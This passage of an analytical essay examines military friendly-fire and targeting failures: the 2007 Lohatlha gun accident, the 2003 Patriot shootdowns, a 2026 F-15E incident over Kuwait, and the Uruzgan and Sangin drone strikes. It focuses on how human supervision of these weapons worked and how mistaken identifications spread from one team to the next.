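Young did not accept that nobody had been negligent. He told Engelbrecht that the information available suggested the end-stops had not been in place, and that fitting them should be standard procedure. He had doubted a purely mechanical cause from the start. In ITWeb's earlier article, he said he had seen a gun of this kind go out of control several times during firing trials in the 1990s. The testers had used two steel poles and a rope to restrain it, he said, but the gun eventually knocked them down. He also said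 its manufacturer, Oerlikon, had warned against fully automatic control. Young knew the field but was not a detached observer, because his company had worked on two upgrade programmes for air defence artillery.

Members of parliament had asked much the same questions in the debate of 18 October. One asked why the clamps had not been in place and who was responsible for them. The same member asked whether the guns had service records and whether the technician had declared the gun safe, given that the department had admitted in its annual reports that it was short of money for maintenance. Another pointed out that some of the crew were apparently volunteers with a few months' training. Pieter Groenewald of the Freedom Front Plus, a small opposition party, said that mechanical stops should have kept the gun within its field of fire.

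The board left most of these questions unanswered and put much of the blame on an outsider. Lekota said that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer, which he did not name, had neither reported this to South Africa nor explained how to correct it. That is a serious failing if true, but ten sheared pins in 48 guns also suggest that the army's own inspections had been missing them. An army investigating itself also has an obvious interest in finding a cause abroad. According to Semono, the technical committee did include independent engineers and scientists. Kirsten (2008) presented its work in *Accident investigation* at a South African research conference that November.

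Lekota had promised to make the results public, but Groenewald was still demanding the full report when Lindiwe Sisulu was minister, between 2009 and 2012. According to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, Sisulu confirmed that the report was complete but said that, because the incident was sensitive, the chief of the defence force would brief her on the findings in person if she asked. Groenewald reasonably objected that the gun also had static safety pins to fix its firing area, so one broken pin could not be the whole explanation. The finding of a broken part is well supported, but the finding of no negligence is much less so because it depends on evidence about clamps and stops that outsiders have not been able to check.

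The army acted on the mechanical finding. It had already stopped firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns, according to an official reply published by People's Assembly. The board then recommended that the guns be inspected and maintained before any further training, that training use no live ammunition, and that the weapon be redesigned for safer handling and retested before the army accepted it back.

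### How it became a robot killing

Within a week, some publications were describing the gun as a robot. Boing Boing (2007) quoted Noah Shachtman of Wired, who wrote that advanced weapons are "essentially robotic" and that once in a while they "start firing mysteriously on their own". Gizmodo's headline was "Robot Cannon Goes Berserk, Kills 9". Lemonodor's blog post *A Taste Of The Future* (2007) mocked the difference between that headline and the minister's statement. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) merged the two accounts, reporting that the gun fired for an eighth of a second and then ran out of ammunition. Time described a test of robotic cannons that could find targets and reload themselves.

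Engadget, which had earlier reported the software theory, relayed a better-informed view from Jim O'Halloran of the defence publisher Jane's, who said this was "not a robot gone out of control". He suspected that a jammed shell had set off the stored ammunition. He was wrong about which part had failed, but right that the failure was mechanical. Even so, Democracy Now!'s *Robotic Gun Kills Nine South African Soldiers* (2007) still used the robot label on 23 October. More recently, the journal article *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa* (2025) mentions the accident in a passage on automated weapons and calls the gun "computerized".

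The label does some harm because it directs attention to the software. Rewriting all of the gun's code would not have fixed the ten broken pins. An autonomous gun on the same mount would have the same weakness, because a correct command to stay still has no effect once the gearbox stops responding.

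## The Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft in Iraq, 2003

In March and April 2003, US Army crews operating the Patriot, a computerised air-defence missile system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. The Patriot launchers and missiles worked, but the software reported enemy missiles where there were none, and the soldiers at the consoles believed it. At Lohatlha, by contrast, a mechanical part broke and the computer had no known role. Both Patriot shootdowns happened during the invasion of Iraq, before the insurgency, when the enemy was a regular army with ballistic missiles.

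### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a small crew watches screens. The radar tracks an object's movement, and the computer compares the track with stored criteria to label the object as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and so flies straight at the battery. The system also sends an IFF query. The crew sees only the resulting symbol, not the object itself. They can add information the computer lacks, such as that friendly jets are due home, but only if somebody has told them.

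John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes Patriot an operator-supervised weapon in that mode. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

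The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft do not fly that high, and commanders in a nuclear war would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. The Army began using the mode in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to work through every step of an engagement. Anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft, but no Patriot hit one, and Hawley thinks the Army left the war overconfident. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against reliance on the automatic mode, but the Army ignored it.

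### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the pilot began descending from 23,000 feet about 16 miles from a Patriot battery, whose crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado's descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol appeared showing one coming directly at the Patriot crew. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, believing they were defending themselves. The missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, before either airman could eject.

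The board named eight contributory factors. Perhaps the most basic was that the computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles on sale around the world, and the board thought they should have reflected what Iraq actually had. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about recognising false alarms.

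The battery was also working without its normal communications links. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, a term that here does not refer to software. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

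According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed transponder, the device that answers IFF queries. It found that the Patriot crew had followed the procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, and nobody faced discipline. The RAF board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it counted those rules among the causes. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Each country's account emphasises the other's failings to some extent, although the board also included the Tornado's own fault. The board's account is more useful because it explains how a crew could follow every instruction and still kill two allies.

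### When an aircraft does not answer

IFF has five modes, which can work together or separately. Coalition aircraft over Iraq used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, and there was also an encrypted Mode 4. A friendly aircraft can identify itself only if its transponder has power, both sides hold valid codes and the signals get through.

On the Tornado, ground crew tested Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that did not trigger the cockpit warning. The crew had no reason to use the procedures for flying home with a broken IFF, so they followed the published route and height, which planners had set without considering the Patriot batteries' positions.

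The battery's Mode 4 IFF equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, possibly because of the missing links to headquarters. The board considered the missing codes a contributory factor. However, if the power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole transponder, Mode 1 codes would have made no difference.

The Tornado's failure to identify itself fit a wider pattern. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it.

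The panel's figures also show why silence is weak evidence that a track is hostile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If one friendly flight in a hundred had failed to answer (an assumed figure), there would have been 410 silent friendly flights and nine missiles, so a silent track would have been friendly about 98 per cent of the time. The computer also looked at flight paths, which greatly improves the odds of a correct identification, but the broad criteria removed part of that protection.

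Even a very accurate system does badly at such odds. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, a rate of about 0.005 per cent, but those shootdowns made up two of its 11 engagements.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders let Patriot batteries stay in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that no missile could be fired until somebody returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before the system engaged anything.

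Pilots had also become wary of the Patriots. On 25 March, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system had targeted it (FlightGlobal, 2004). Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding American Patriots was one of his main concerns (UPI, 2003). The same UPI report put the traffic over Iraq at more than 1,000 aircraft a day.

On 2 April, White was flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. According to CENTCOM's summary, as described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to a command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the target. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident"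 that the missile was real, and White was killed when the Americans fired.

Hawley gives a different account of how it ended. He writes that the tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

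| Question | CENTCOM's summary, in The Washington Post | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What did the radar show? | White's jet, which the operators mistook for a missile | A false missile track that came from electromagnetic interference |
| What caused the launch? | The command centre ordered two missiles | The order to ready the launchers set off an automatic launch |
| Why did the missile hit the jet? | The jet was the object they were tracking | The missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile and locked onto the jet |
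| Did anyone face discipline? | No | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director |

The two accounts of discipline may both be true, since commanders can decline to act on a board's recommendation. The cause is harder to determine. Hawley's account explains how experienced operators could confuse an aircraft with a much faster missile, which CENTCOM did not explain. It also fits the report in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures. But Hawley was writing nearly 14 years later, and the Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

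The disagreement affects what a remedy could achieve. If the radars were tracking White's jet, a reliable IFF reply might have saved him. If the track was false, no aircraft was there to answer a query, and even a perfect transponder on his jet might not have helped.

If the track was false, the second battery's report was also much weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each radar shows a false missile once in a thousand occasions. If the errors are independent, two radars will show the same one about once in a million. If one source of interference affects both radars, they may agree nearly every time the interference occurs, and the second report adds almost no evidence. The operators treated the agreement as confirmation without knowing whether the two reports had a common cause.

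### Why people are poor monitors

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked how to make crews vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question led to an investigation by Hawley and his colleagues.

Hawley's explanation starts with how hard people find it to watch a screen closely for hours when nothing unusual happens. A long run of correct results then convinces operators that checking is unnecessary, which is how automation bias develops. People who only watch also understand the situation less well than those doing the work, so when an alarm comes, the operator has to use part of the available minute to work out what is happening. Over months, operators who rarely take control lose the skill to do it well.

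More automation can therefore call for more training. After 1991 the Army instead reduced both the experience of its Patriot crews and their training. The remaining training relied heavily on rote drills. Hawley compares the resulting crews to the software, which handles familiar situations but fails in ambiguous ones. Crews trained this way will tend to fail in the same situations as the machine they supervise.

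Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". US policy had required "positive human control" of systems such as Patriot for about 20 years. But according to Hawley, nobody had clearly defined the term, and in practice it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console.

### When a human decision counts

A simple formula helps to test that conclusion:

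chance of a wrong launch = chance of a false track × chance that the crew accepts it

If a crew accepts 99 false tracks in every 100, its presence prevents only 1 per cent of the wrong launches. To do better, operators need information the computer has not used, time to weigh it, and the confidence to overrule the label. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but its picture of the airspace was poor and its training favoured firing early. The soldiers made a real decision in the legal sense, but they mostly followed the computer's classification.

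The F/A-18 shootdown fits Hawley's conclusion less well. Commanders had deliberately put a human step before the launch. If Hawley is right about the order, that step failed because an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire, not because the person in charge approved the computer's proposal without question. Even a fresh and attentive expert could make that mistake. The case therefore supports his complaint that automatic mode gave operators too few chances to intervene more than it supports his claim that people are bad at monitoring.

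The evidence is also selective, because investigators study the false tracks that led to deaths, and there is no public count of those that crews rejected in the same weeks. If crews rejected hundreds, they were a far better safeguard than the two shootdowns suggest. Hawley does have a strong record of prediction. He recalls that a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. This is his own account, but the paper's early date makes it harder to dismiss his analysis as hindsight.

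The Defense Science Board was more hopeful, concluding that giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training, could correct the problem. The RAF's findings support this, since a crew that had learnt to use more of the minute it had to decide would probably have seen the Tornado's label change. The Army's own board believed there was enough evidence to abort the other missile in flight, before it reached White's aircraft. Hawley calls that judgement hindsight bias, but if the board was right, a better-prepared crew might have saved White.

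Hawley thinks armies can use such systems prudently if they accept that the machine can be wrong, train crews on difficult cases and let designers make changes after seeing operators use a prototype. Air traffic control and aircraft carrier decks show that organisations can stay careful for years in dangerous work. But he doubts that the Army will do what this requires, because its normal personnel practices move soldiers on before they become expert.

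More checking also slows a crew's response to real missiles. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and those missiles killed no coalition soldiers. With more checking, a crew may not keep up in a mass attack, so the remedy suits a single doubtful track with a minute to spare much better than a salvo. Hawley's conclusion therefore holds in a narrower form. A person at the console can be a safeguard, but commanders cannot assume that an operator's presence is enough to provide one.

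### What changed afterwards

As the quickest remedy, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them after White's death from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again in the campaign. The restriction did no harm because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, but against an enemy who kept launching them, approval would often have come too late. The Air Force still held the authority to approve engagements when Hawley wrote in 2017.

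The British concentrated on the silent transponder. The senior officer who reviewed the RAF inquiry recommended that every aircraft check after take-off that it could answer an IFF query from a control authority, and that the cockpit warning work in every kind of failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way. The Defense Science Board also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. US forces have since adopted Mode 5, a newer encrypted IFF system.

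The Army added checks to the decisions that lead to a Patriot launch. Instructors began using incidents like those of 2003 in training and teaching crews how to question the computer's label. However, Hawley found that training had not become much longer and that the same kinds of error still occurred in operational tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no figures, so it is unclear how much the changes reduced the risk.

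A later US Navy case, involving a ship with different weapons from a Patriot battery, suggests that crews still act on false identifications in crowded airspace. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group during operations against the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship had falsely identified the jet as an anti-ship missile, and the first signs of the mistake included a radio call of "Stop shooting at us". The Navy's findings, covered in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, cited a lack of integrated training.

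### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake. Many people took this to mean ground-launched missiles, and early commentary blamed automated systems. It was easy to compare the incident with 2003, when a Patriot destroyed the Tornado over the same country.

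Within days, press reports suggested that a pilot was responsible. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the American jets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also named a Kuwaiti F/A-18. A former pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both reports relied on unnamed sources, and that the Journal's sources knew only the initial reports.

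No official finding on who fired, or why, appears to have come out by early December 2026. In September, Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, listed the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire. This listing supports the general description of the incident but leaves open the question of the pilot.

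If the press reports are right, a person in a cockpit made the kind of error that people had blamed on a machine. The former pilot said that when an aircraft does not identify itself as friendly, the next step is to look at it, and that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. He added that an aircraft that fails to identify itself is still not a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent. It is unclear whether the Americans had their IFF switched on.

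The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba about 21 hours earlier. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press story, says radar had not detected the drone and the soldiers had heard an "all clear" about 20 minutes before it struck. More drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace around the time of the shootdown, according to The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*. A pilot who has just seen what happens when a real attacker is missed may demand less proof before firing at the next contact, much as the Patriot crews did.

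The Patriot software still contributed to the 2003 shootdowns, but the case weakens the claim that automation is the main cause of fratricide. It also shows why no one should assume the cause before investigators have identified the weapon.

### From air defence to a patrol base

Hawley's account of supervision also applies to an automated gun guarding a base against insurgents. Its operator may watch an empty fence for weeks and then have seconds to judge an alarm. For every attacker, thousands of farmers, drivers and policemen may pass the base, so even with a low error rate, a large share of the gun's engagements can be wrong. The air above a base can also be crowded, now that both insurgents and soldiers fly small drones, and telling friendly drones from hostile ones was already a problem at the US base Tower 22 in 2024.

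Communication between allies may be worse in a counter-insurgency. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado belonged to an army with a command network and was waiting for a shipment of communications equipment. A village police post may have no connection to a foreign army's network, and its officers may not know which gun is covering their road. A warning about a friendly patrol would then depend on a telephone call and an interpreter.

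The technical remedies transfer less well to counter-insurgency. Engineers could tighten Patriot's criteria because anti-radiation missiles fly in known ways, but an insurgent can't be told from a shepherd by how he walks. Air planners can publish return corridors and require every aircraft to carry a transponder, but they can't make people in a market follow set routes or carry transponders. The case for speed is also weaker on the ground, where soldiers often have time to shout to a man approaching a fence or send someone to look.

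In counter-insurgency, commanders also lose the option that ended the Patriot shootdowns, which was to forbid the batteries to fire. The Air Force could do this because Iraq had stopped launching missiles and had almost no aircraft left in the sky. Insurgents may attack a base on any night for years, and a gun that always needs approval from a distant headquarters leaves the soldiers it protects exposed throughout that time.

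## Two drone strikes in Afghanistan: Uruzgan 2010 and Sangin 2011

In February 2010, US forces in the Afghan province of Uruzgan killed up to 23 civilians whom a Predator drone crew had been watching for hours. In April 2011, a Predator missile killed two Americans near Sangin. Both strikes took place during operations against insurgents, so they are closer to the use of armed machines in counter-insurgency than the broken gun at Lohatlha or the Patriot shootdowns. However, people flew the drones and chose the targets. They also misidentified the targets themselves and passed the error to one another, whereas the Patriot crews had believed a computer's label.

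### Three vehicles before dawn

The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructed the Uruzgan strike from the US Army's investigation file in a long essay that begins with *Under Afghan Skies (1)* (Geographical Imaginations). The victims came from poor villages in the neighbouring province of Daikundi. They included students, shopkeepers, men looking for work in Iran, and families with children. Most were Hazaras, a minority whom the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety.

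According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), helicopters landed 12 US Special Forces soldiers and about 50 Afghan soldiers and police near the village of Khod at about three that morning. They had come to find a bomb factory, but their orders barred them from searching before 06:15. While they waited, they intercepted radio messages calling Taliban fighters to gather for an attack.

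At 04:54 the crew of an AC-130, a large armed aircraft, reported trucks "full of hot spots" five or six kilometres from the nearest troops. The air controller on the ground, who passed messages between his commander and the aircraft, immediately answered that "those vehicles are bad", although he had not seen them. Twenty minutes later the crew was ready to fire, but the ground commander held back because the vehicles were far away and nobody had positively identified weapons.

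When the gunship ran low on fuel at 05:34, only the Predator was left to follow the vehicles. The Predator's crew sat at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, and video analysts in Florida watched the same pictures. The infrared camera showed people as warm shapes in black and white. Gregory cites an estimate that even at full magnification, the picture was about as sharp as what a legally blind driver would see. The camera had a very narrow view, so the operator mostly kept it on the leading pick-up. Everyone in the back of the pick-up was male, and the women and children were in the other two vehicles.

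The troops at Khod could not see any of this because they had not brought a video receiver, and the Predator crew did not know that. Without video, the ground commander depended on the pilot's description, and the pilot repeatedly said the people were "moving tactically". He later explained that he meant they did not move randomly, as he expected normal civilians to. He also told investigators that the crew had seen long cylindrical objects about 200 times, then reduced the number of weapons to about 30, and finally conceded that the analysts had confirmed one or perhaps two. The investigators counted three confirmed weapons in more than three and a half hours, possibly the same weapon three times. Rifles are common in rural Afghanistan, so finding so few among so many men suggested, if anything, that this was not an attacking force.

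### How the doubts disappeared

Several people did have doubts that morning. The third part, Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, shows what happened to their messages.

| Time | What one team reported or decided | What the next team heard |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38 | Analysts in Florida saw two children beside one vehicle | The pilot told the air controller about "two possible children" |
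| About 05:45 | The ground commander asked for more aircraft as a precaution | Helicopter crews took off to join a firefight with 35 to 50 Taliban, who had trucks with heavy weapons |
| About 07:10 | Analysts thought the vehicles were leaving and were too far away to be outflanking the troops | Nothing, because the pilot did not pass it on |
| After 08:00 | Officers at Kandahar decided to have the vehicles stopped and searched | Nothing, because nobody told the ground commander |

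The crew did not believe the analysts' reports of children. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quick to report children but not rifles. The pilot later told investigators that when the crew was unsure of an analyst's report, it added the word "possible". About two hours after the first report, the air controller asked whether the children were toddlers or teenagers. The crew answered that they were in their early teens, but did not ask the analysts first. The analysts then revised their count to a single adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon is just as dangerous.

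The request for aircraft changed meaning because it used an informal term. Special Forces said "AirTIC" when they expected a fight and wanted aircraft nearby, whereas "TIC", for troops in contact, meant that the fight had started. The request had lost the "Air" by the time it reached the helicopter base. The helicopter crews' description of the target also included a heavy weapon before they saw the vehicles, although nobody had seen one.

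Just before seven, two American jets flew overhead and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The analysts correctly judged that the travellers were leaving. The pilot told investigators that treating the turn as a possible attempt to outflank the troops had been "the most conservative call" because it kept them safe. One investigator, a former brigade commander, had taken "conservative" to mean not firing.

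At Kandahar, Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer, watched the video and found no hostile act or hostile intent. The vehicles were then 12.8 kilometres from the troops, so he recommended a show of force or another of the graded steps short of lethal fire. His commander agreed to send helicopters to make the vehicles stop. To reach the ground commander, the officers had to send a text to Nevada. The pilot would then radio the controller, who would ask his commander to switch on a satellite phone. The officers did not hurry, because the vehicles were so far away.

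The ground commander did not know about this plan. He had heard distant firing and new radio messages about two groups of fighters joining up, and his men had seen women and children leaving nearby villages, which in his experience happened before an attack. He believed the vehicles were surrounding him, and he cleared two Army Kiowa helicopters to attack. *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015), an article reposted on the blog Dead Wild Roses and so a weak source, says the helicopter crews heard about three weapons and 21 "military-age males" but not about any children. The firing stopped when somebody saw brightly coloured clothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The Predator did not fire, although Rawnsley, in *Did a Predator Just Kill Two U.S. Troops?*, and many others have called Uruzgan a drone strike.

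### The findings on Uruzgan

U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives the official count as up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The Army made 23 payments of $5,000 each to the families of the dead. Rawnsley cites a lower American count of 15 or 16 men, one woman and three children.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the Predator crew had reported inaccurately and had ignored or played down signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force. The command posts had failed to analyse the situation for the ground commander, who did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. McHale nevertheless credited him with patience for letting the situation develop for several hours. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two.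 He also ordered new training, including standard terms for use under stress. McHale wanted the Army to stop using the term "military-age male", because it implied that every adult man was a fighter.

The Predator crew's squadron commander blamed the air controller, who he said had been leaning towards a strike before the drone arrived. The US Air Force (2010) spread the responsibility more widely, over both ground and air units. The commander's criticism has some merit, since the controller called the vehicles bad within moments of the first report. But the crew had more than three hours and a better view than the controller, and used them mainly to look for evidence to support his guess.

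Holder's *Compliance Trap* (2022), published by the campaign group Article 36, argues more radically that asking soldiers to follow the law more carefully will not by itself protect civilians. In this account, labels such as "military-aged males" and "flanking" helped to produce the finding of hostile intent that made the strike appear lawful. That describes the ground commander's decision well, but it is less convincing about Cowan, who applied the same rules to the same video and concluded that there were no grounds for a strike. His advice might have saved the travellers if it had reached Khod.

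### Three men in a poppy field

The Sangin strike took minutes rather than hours. Early reports, including the Los Angeles Times' *2 U.S. troops killed by ‘friendly fire’ in Afghanistan* (2011), described the victims as moving on foot towards other Marines, who mistook them for attackers. The later investigation found that they were lying in a field and shooting away from the rest of their platoon. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* gives the fullest public account of the investigation's 381-page report.

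On the morning of 6 April, about two dozen Marines were searching a road for bombs. Seven men went west of it to guard against an ambush. Their orders were to stop about 50 yards out, but walls blocked the way and they went farther. Somebody then fired at them, probably from buildings still farther west, and they lay down and fired back. Their lieutenant told his headquarters that all his men were on the road or within 50 yards of it, but some were more than 200 yards away.

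The Predator pilot, again in Nevada, saw three blurred figures in a poppy field and at first warned that they could be animals. At 08:41 he saw their rifles flash and concluded that they were the enemy. The flashes pointed west, away from the road. An analyst in Indiana noticed this and typed that three friendly people were shooting west. He then withdrew the word "friendly" and wrote that he could not tell who they were, but he remained certain about the direction.

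The analyst's messages went to a coordinator and a trainee in California, who thought the men were firing east, towards the Marines. They asked him to check again and did not tell the pilot about the disagreement. The analyst could not hear the radio traffic indicating that a strike was imminent. The Marines' battalion had recently changed its procedures to keep analysts' comments from delaying Predator strikes.

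At 08:49, Marines at a patrol base 12 miles away authorised the pilot to fire near a structure marked on their maps as Building 58. The lieutenant warned his men to take cover. A corporal in the field found the building on his map, saw that it was behind them, and shouted that it was the wrong one. The missile killed Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and Benjamin Rast, a Navy medic. Khan (2011), in *Two U.S. Soldiers Killed in Friendly Fire Drone Strike*, calls the strike the first known case of friendly-fire deaths involving an unmanned aircraft.

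Colonel Randy Newman, who investigated the strike, placed much of the blame on the lieutenant for losing track of his men and on two sergeants for inaccurate radio reports about their position. He attributed the deaths to miscommunication and found nobody culpably negligent. He also thought the analysts should have been more insistent about their doubts. They replied that they had been trained not to interrupt when American troops were in danger, unless they saw women and children or a possible war crime. Newman's criticism of them is a little harsh, because the battalion had just made it harder for analysts to interrupt.

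The lieutenant told investigators that enemy fire had mostly died down and that he felt he had the situation under control, so a few more minutes of checking would probably have done little harm. But the Marines at the base could not be sure of that, and more of the platoon might have died if they had delayed during a real assault.

### How a guess hardens

In both cases, people expected to see an enemy before they looked at the drone footage. In Uruzgan, they expected this because of radio messages and earlier fights in the area. In Sangin, they had been told wrongly that all the Marines were near the road, so insurgents were the obvious explanation for armed men in the field. When the Sangin pilot watched the recording afterwards, he saw that the flashes pointed away from the road and could not understand why, at the time, he "saw exactly the opposite".

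Handing the guess from one team to another made it look like evidence. This is easiest to see with odds:

odds after a report = odds before it × strength of the report

The strength of a report is how much more likely it would be if the people were insurgents than if they were not. Suppose the air controller at Khod thinks, from radio messages alone, that the odds are even. The numbers here are invented, but the exchange is close to the real one. He tells the pilot that the vehicles are bad. The pilot then sees men getting out of a truck, which travellers do as often as insurgents, so the strength of this evidence is 1 and the odds should stay even. But the pilot, influenced by what he has heard, reports "tactical movement". The controller cannot see the video and takes this for an independent observation, three times as likely if the men are insurgents, so his odds rise to 3 to 1. He tells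 the pilot, who now reports "lookouts". The controller gives this report the same strength, and his odds rise to 9 to 1. He has gone from 50 per cent to 90 per cent without learning anything about the vehicles. Each man was partly hearing his own opinion repeated, whereas the danger with the two Patriot radars of 2003 was a common source of interference.

Matching radio messages to the vehicles' movements had a similar flaw. The ground commander testified that every insurgent transmission had produced an equal reaction on the ground. But the Taliban talked constantly and the vehicles kept stopping for punctures, river crossings and repairs, so some messages were bound to coincide with stops.

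Eventually, almost nothing the travellers did was treated as evidence that they were civilians. When the crew could not see rifles, it assumed that the men had hidden them under their clothes. Minutes after the analysts saw a man helping a child into a vehicle, the pilot reported a possible use of human shields. When the travellers stopped for dawn prayers, the camera operator took that as a sign of the Taliban. Driving towards Khod was interpreted as an attack, and driving away as an attempt to outflank. An investigator asked the air controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the strike, and he answered that it could have "travelled north".

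However, the danger was real. The troops at Khod found 1,000 machine-gun rounds and 100 sacks of an illegal fertiliser used in bombs, and the Taliban were talking about an attack. A team that assumed every vehicle was innocent would eventually have lost soldiers. The mistake was to link a real threat to these particular vehicles and then stop checking whether the link was correct.

### Where software would have helped

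The most useful software at Uruzgan would have been a program that displayed the vehicles' distance and direction on every screen. It would have removed much of the confusion over their movements without having to identify anybody. Colonel Gus Benton, a senior Special Forces commander at Bagram, north of Kabul, pressed Kandahar for a strike because he thought the vehicles were getting closer to the troops. He had not looked at a map, and he had overlooked a symbol on the video that showed their direction. An investigator told one of Benton's officers that the vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres away at the first sighting and 15 kilometres away when the helicopters attacked. Officers' estimates of how long the vehicles would need to reach Khod ranged from 15 minutes to about three hours.

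Showing the analysts' messages directly to the ground commander would have helped for the same reason. He would have read "children" without the word "possible" that the pilot added, and he would have known that the analysts thought the vehicles were leaving.

It is more doubtful that automatic recognition would have helped. Software that detected children might have supported the analysts, but the analysts had already detected children and the crew had overruled them. A crew could overrule software in the same way, unless a detection also blocked the weapon. Software that detected rifles could have made things worse. Even if it had correctly marked a few "armed adult males", that label would have appeared on every screen at once, with a percentage beside it and none of the analysts' hesitation, and automation bias would have discouraged people from questioning what it meant.

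Speed would also have been a danger. The gunship's crew was ready 20 minutes after the first sighting, and a quicker system for confirming weapons might have led to a strike at that point. Because the ground commander insisted on waiting, the analysts and the lawyer had time to reach the right answer, but nobody told him in time.

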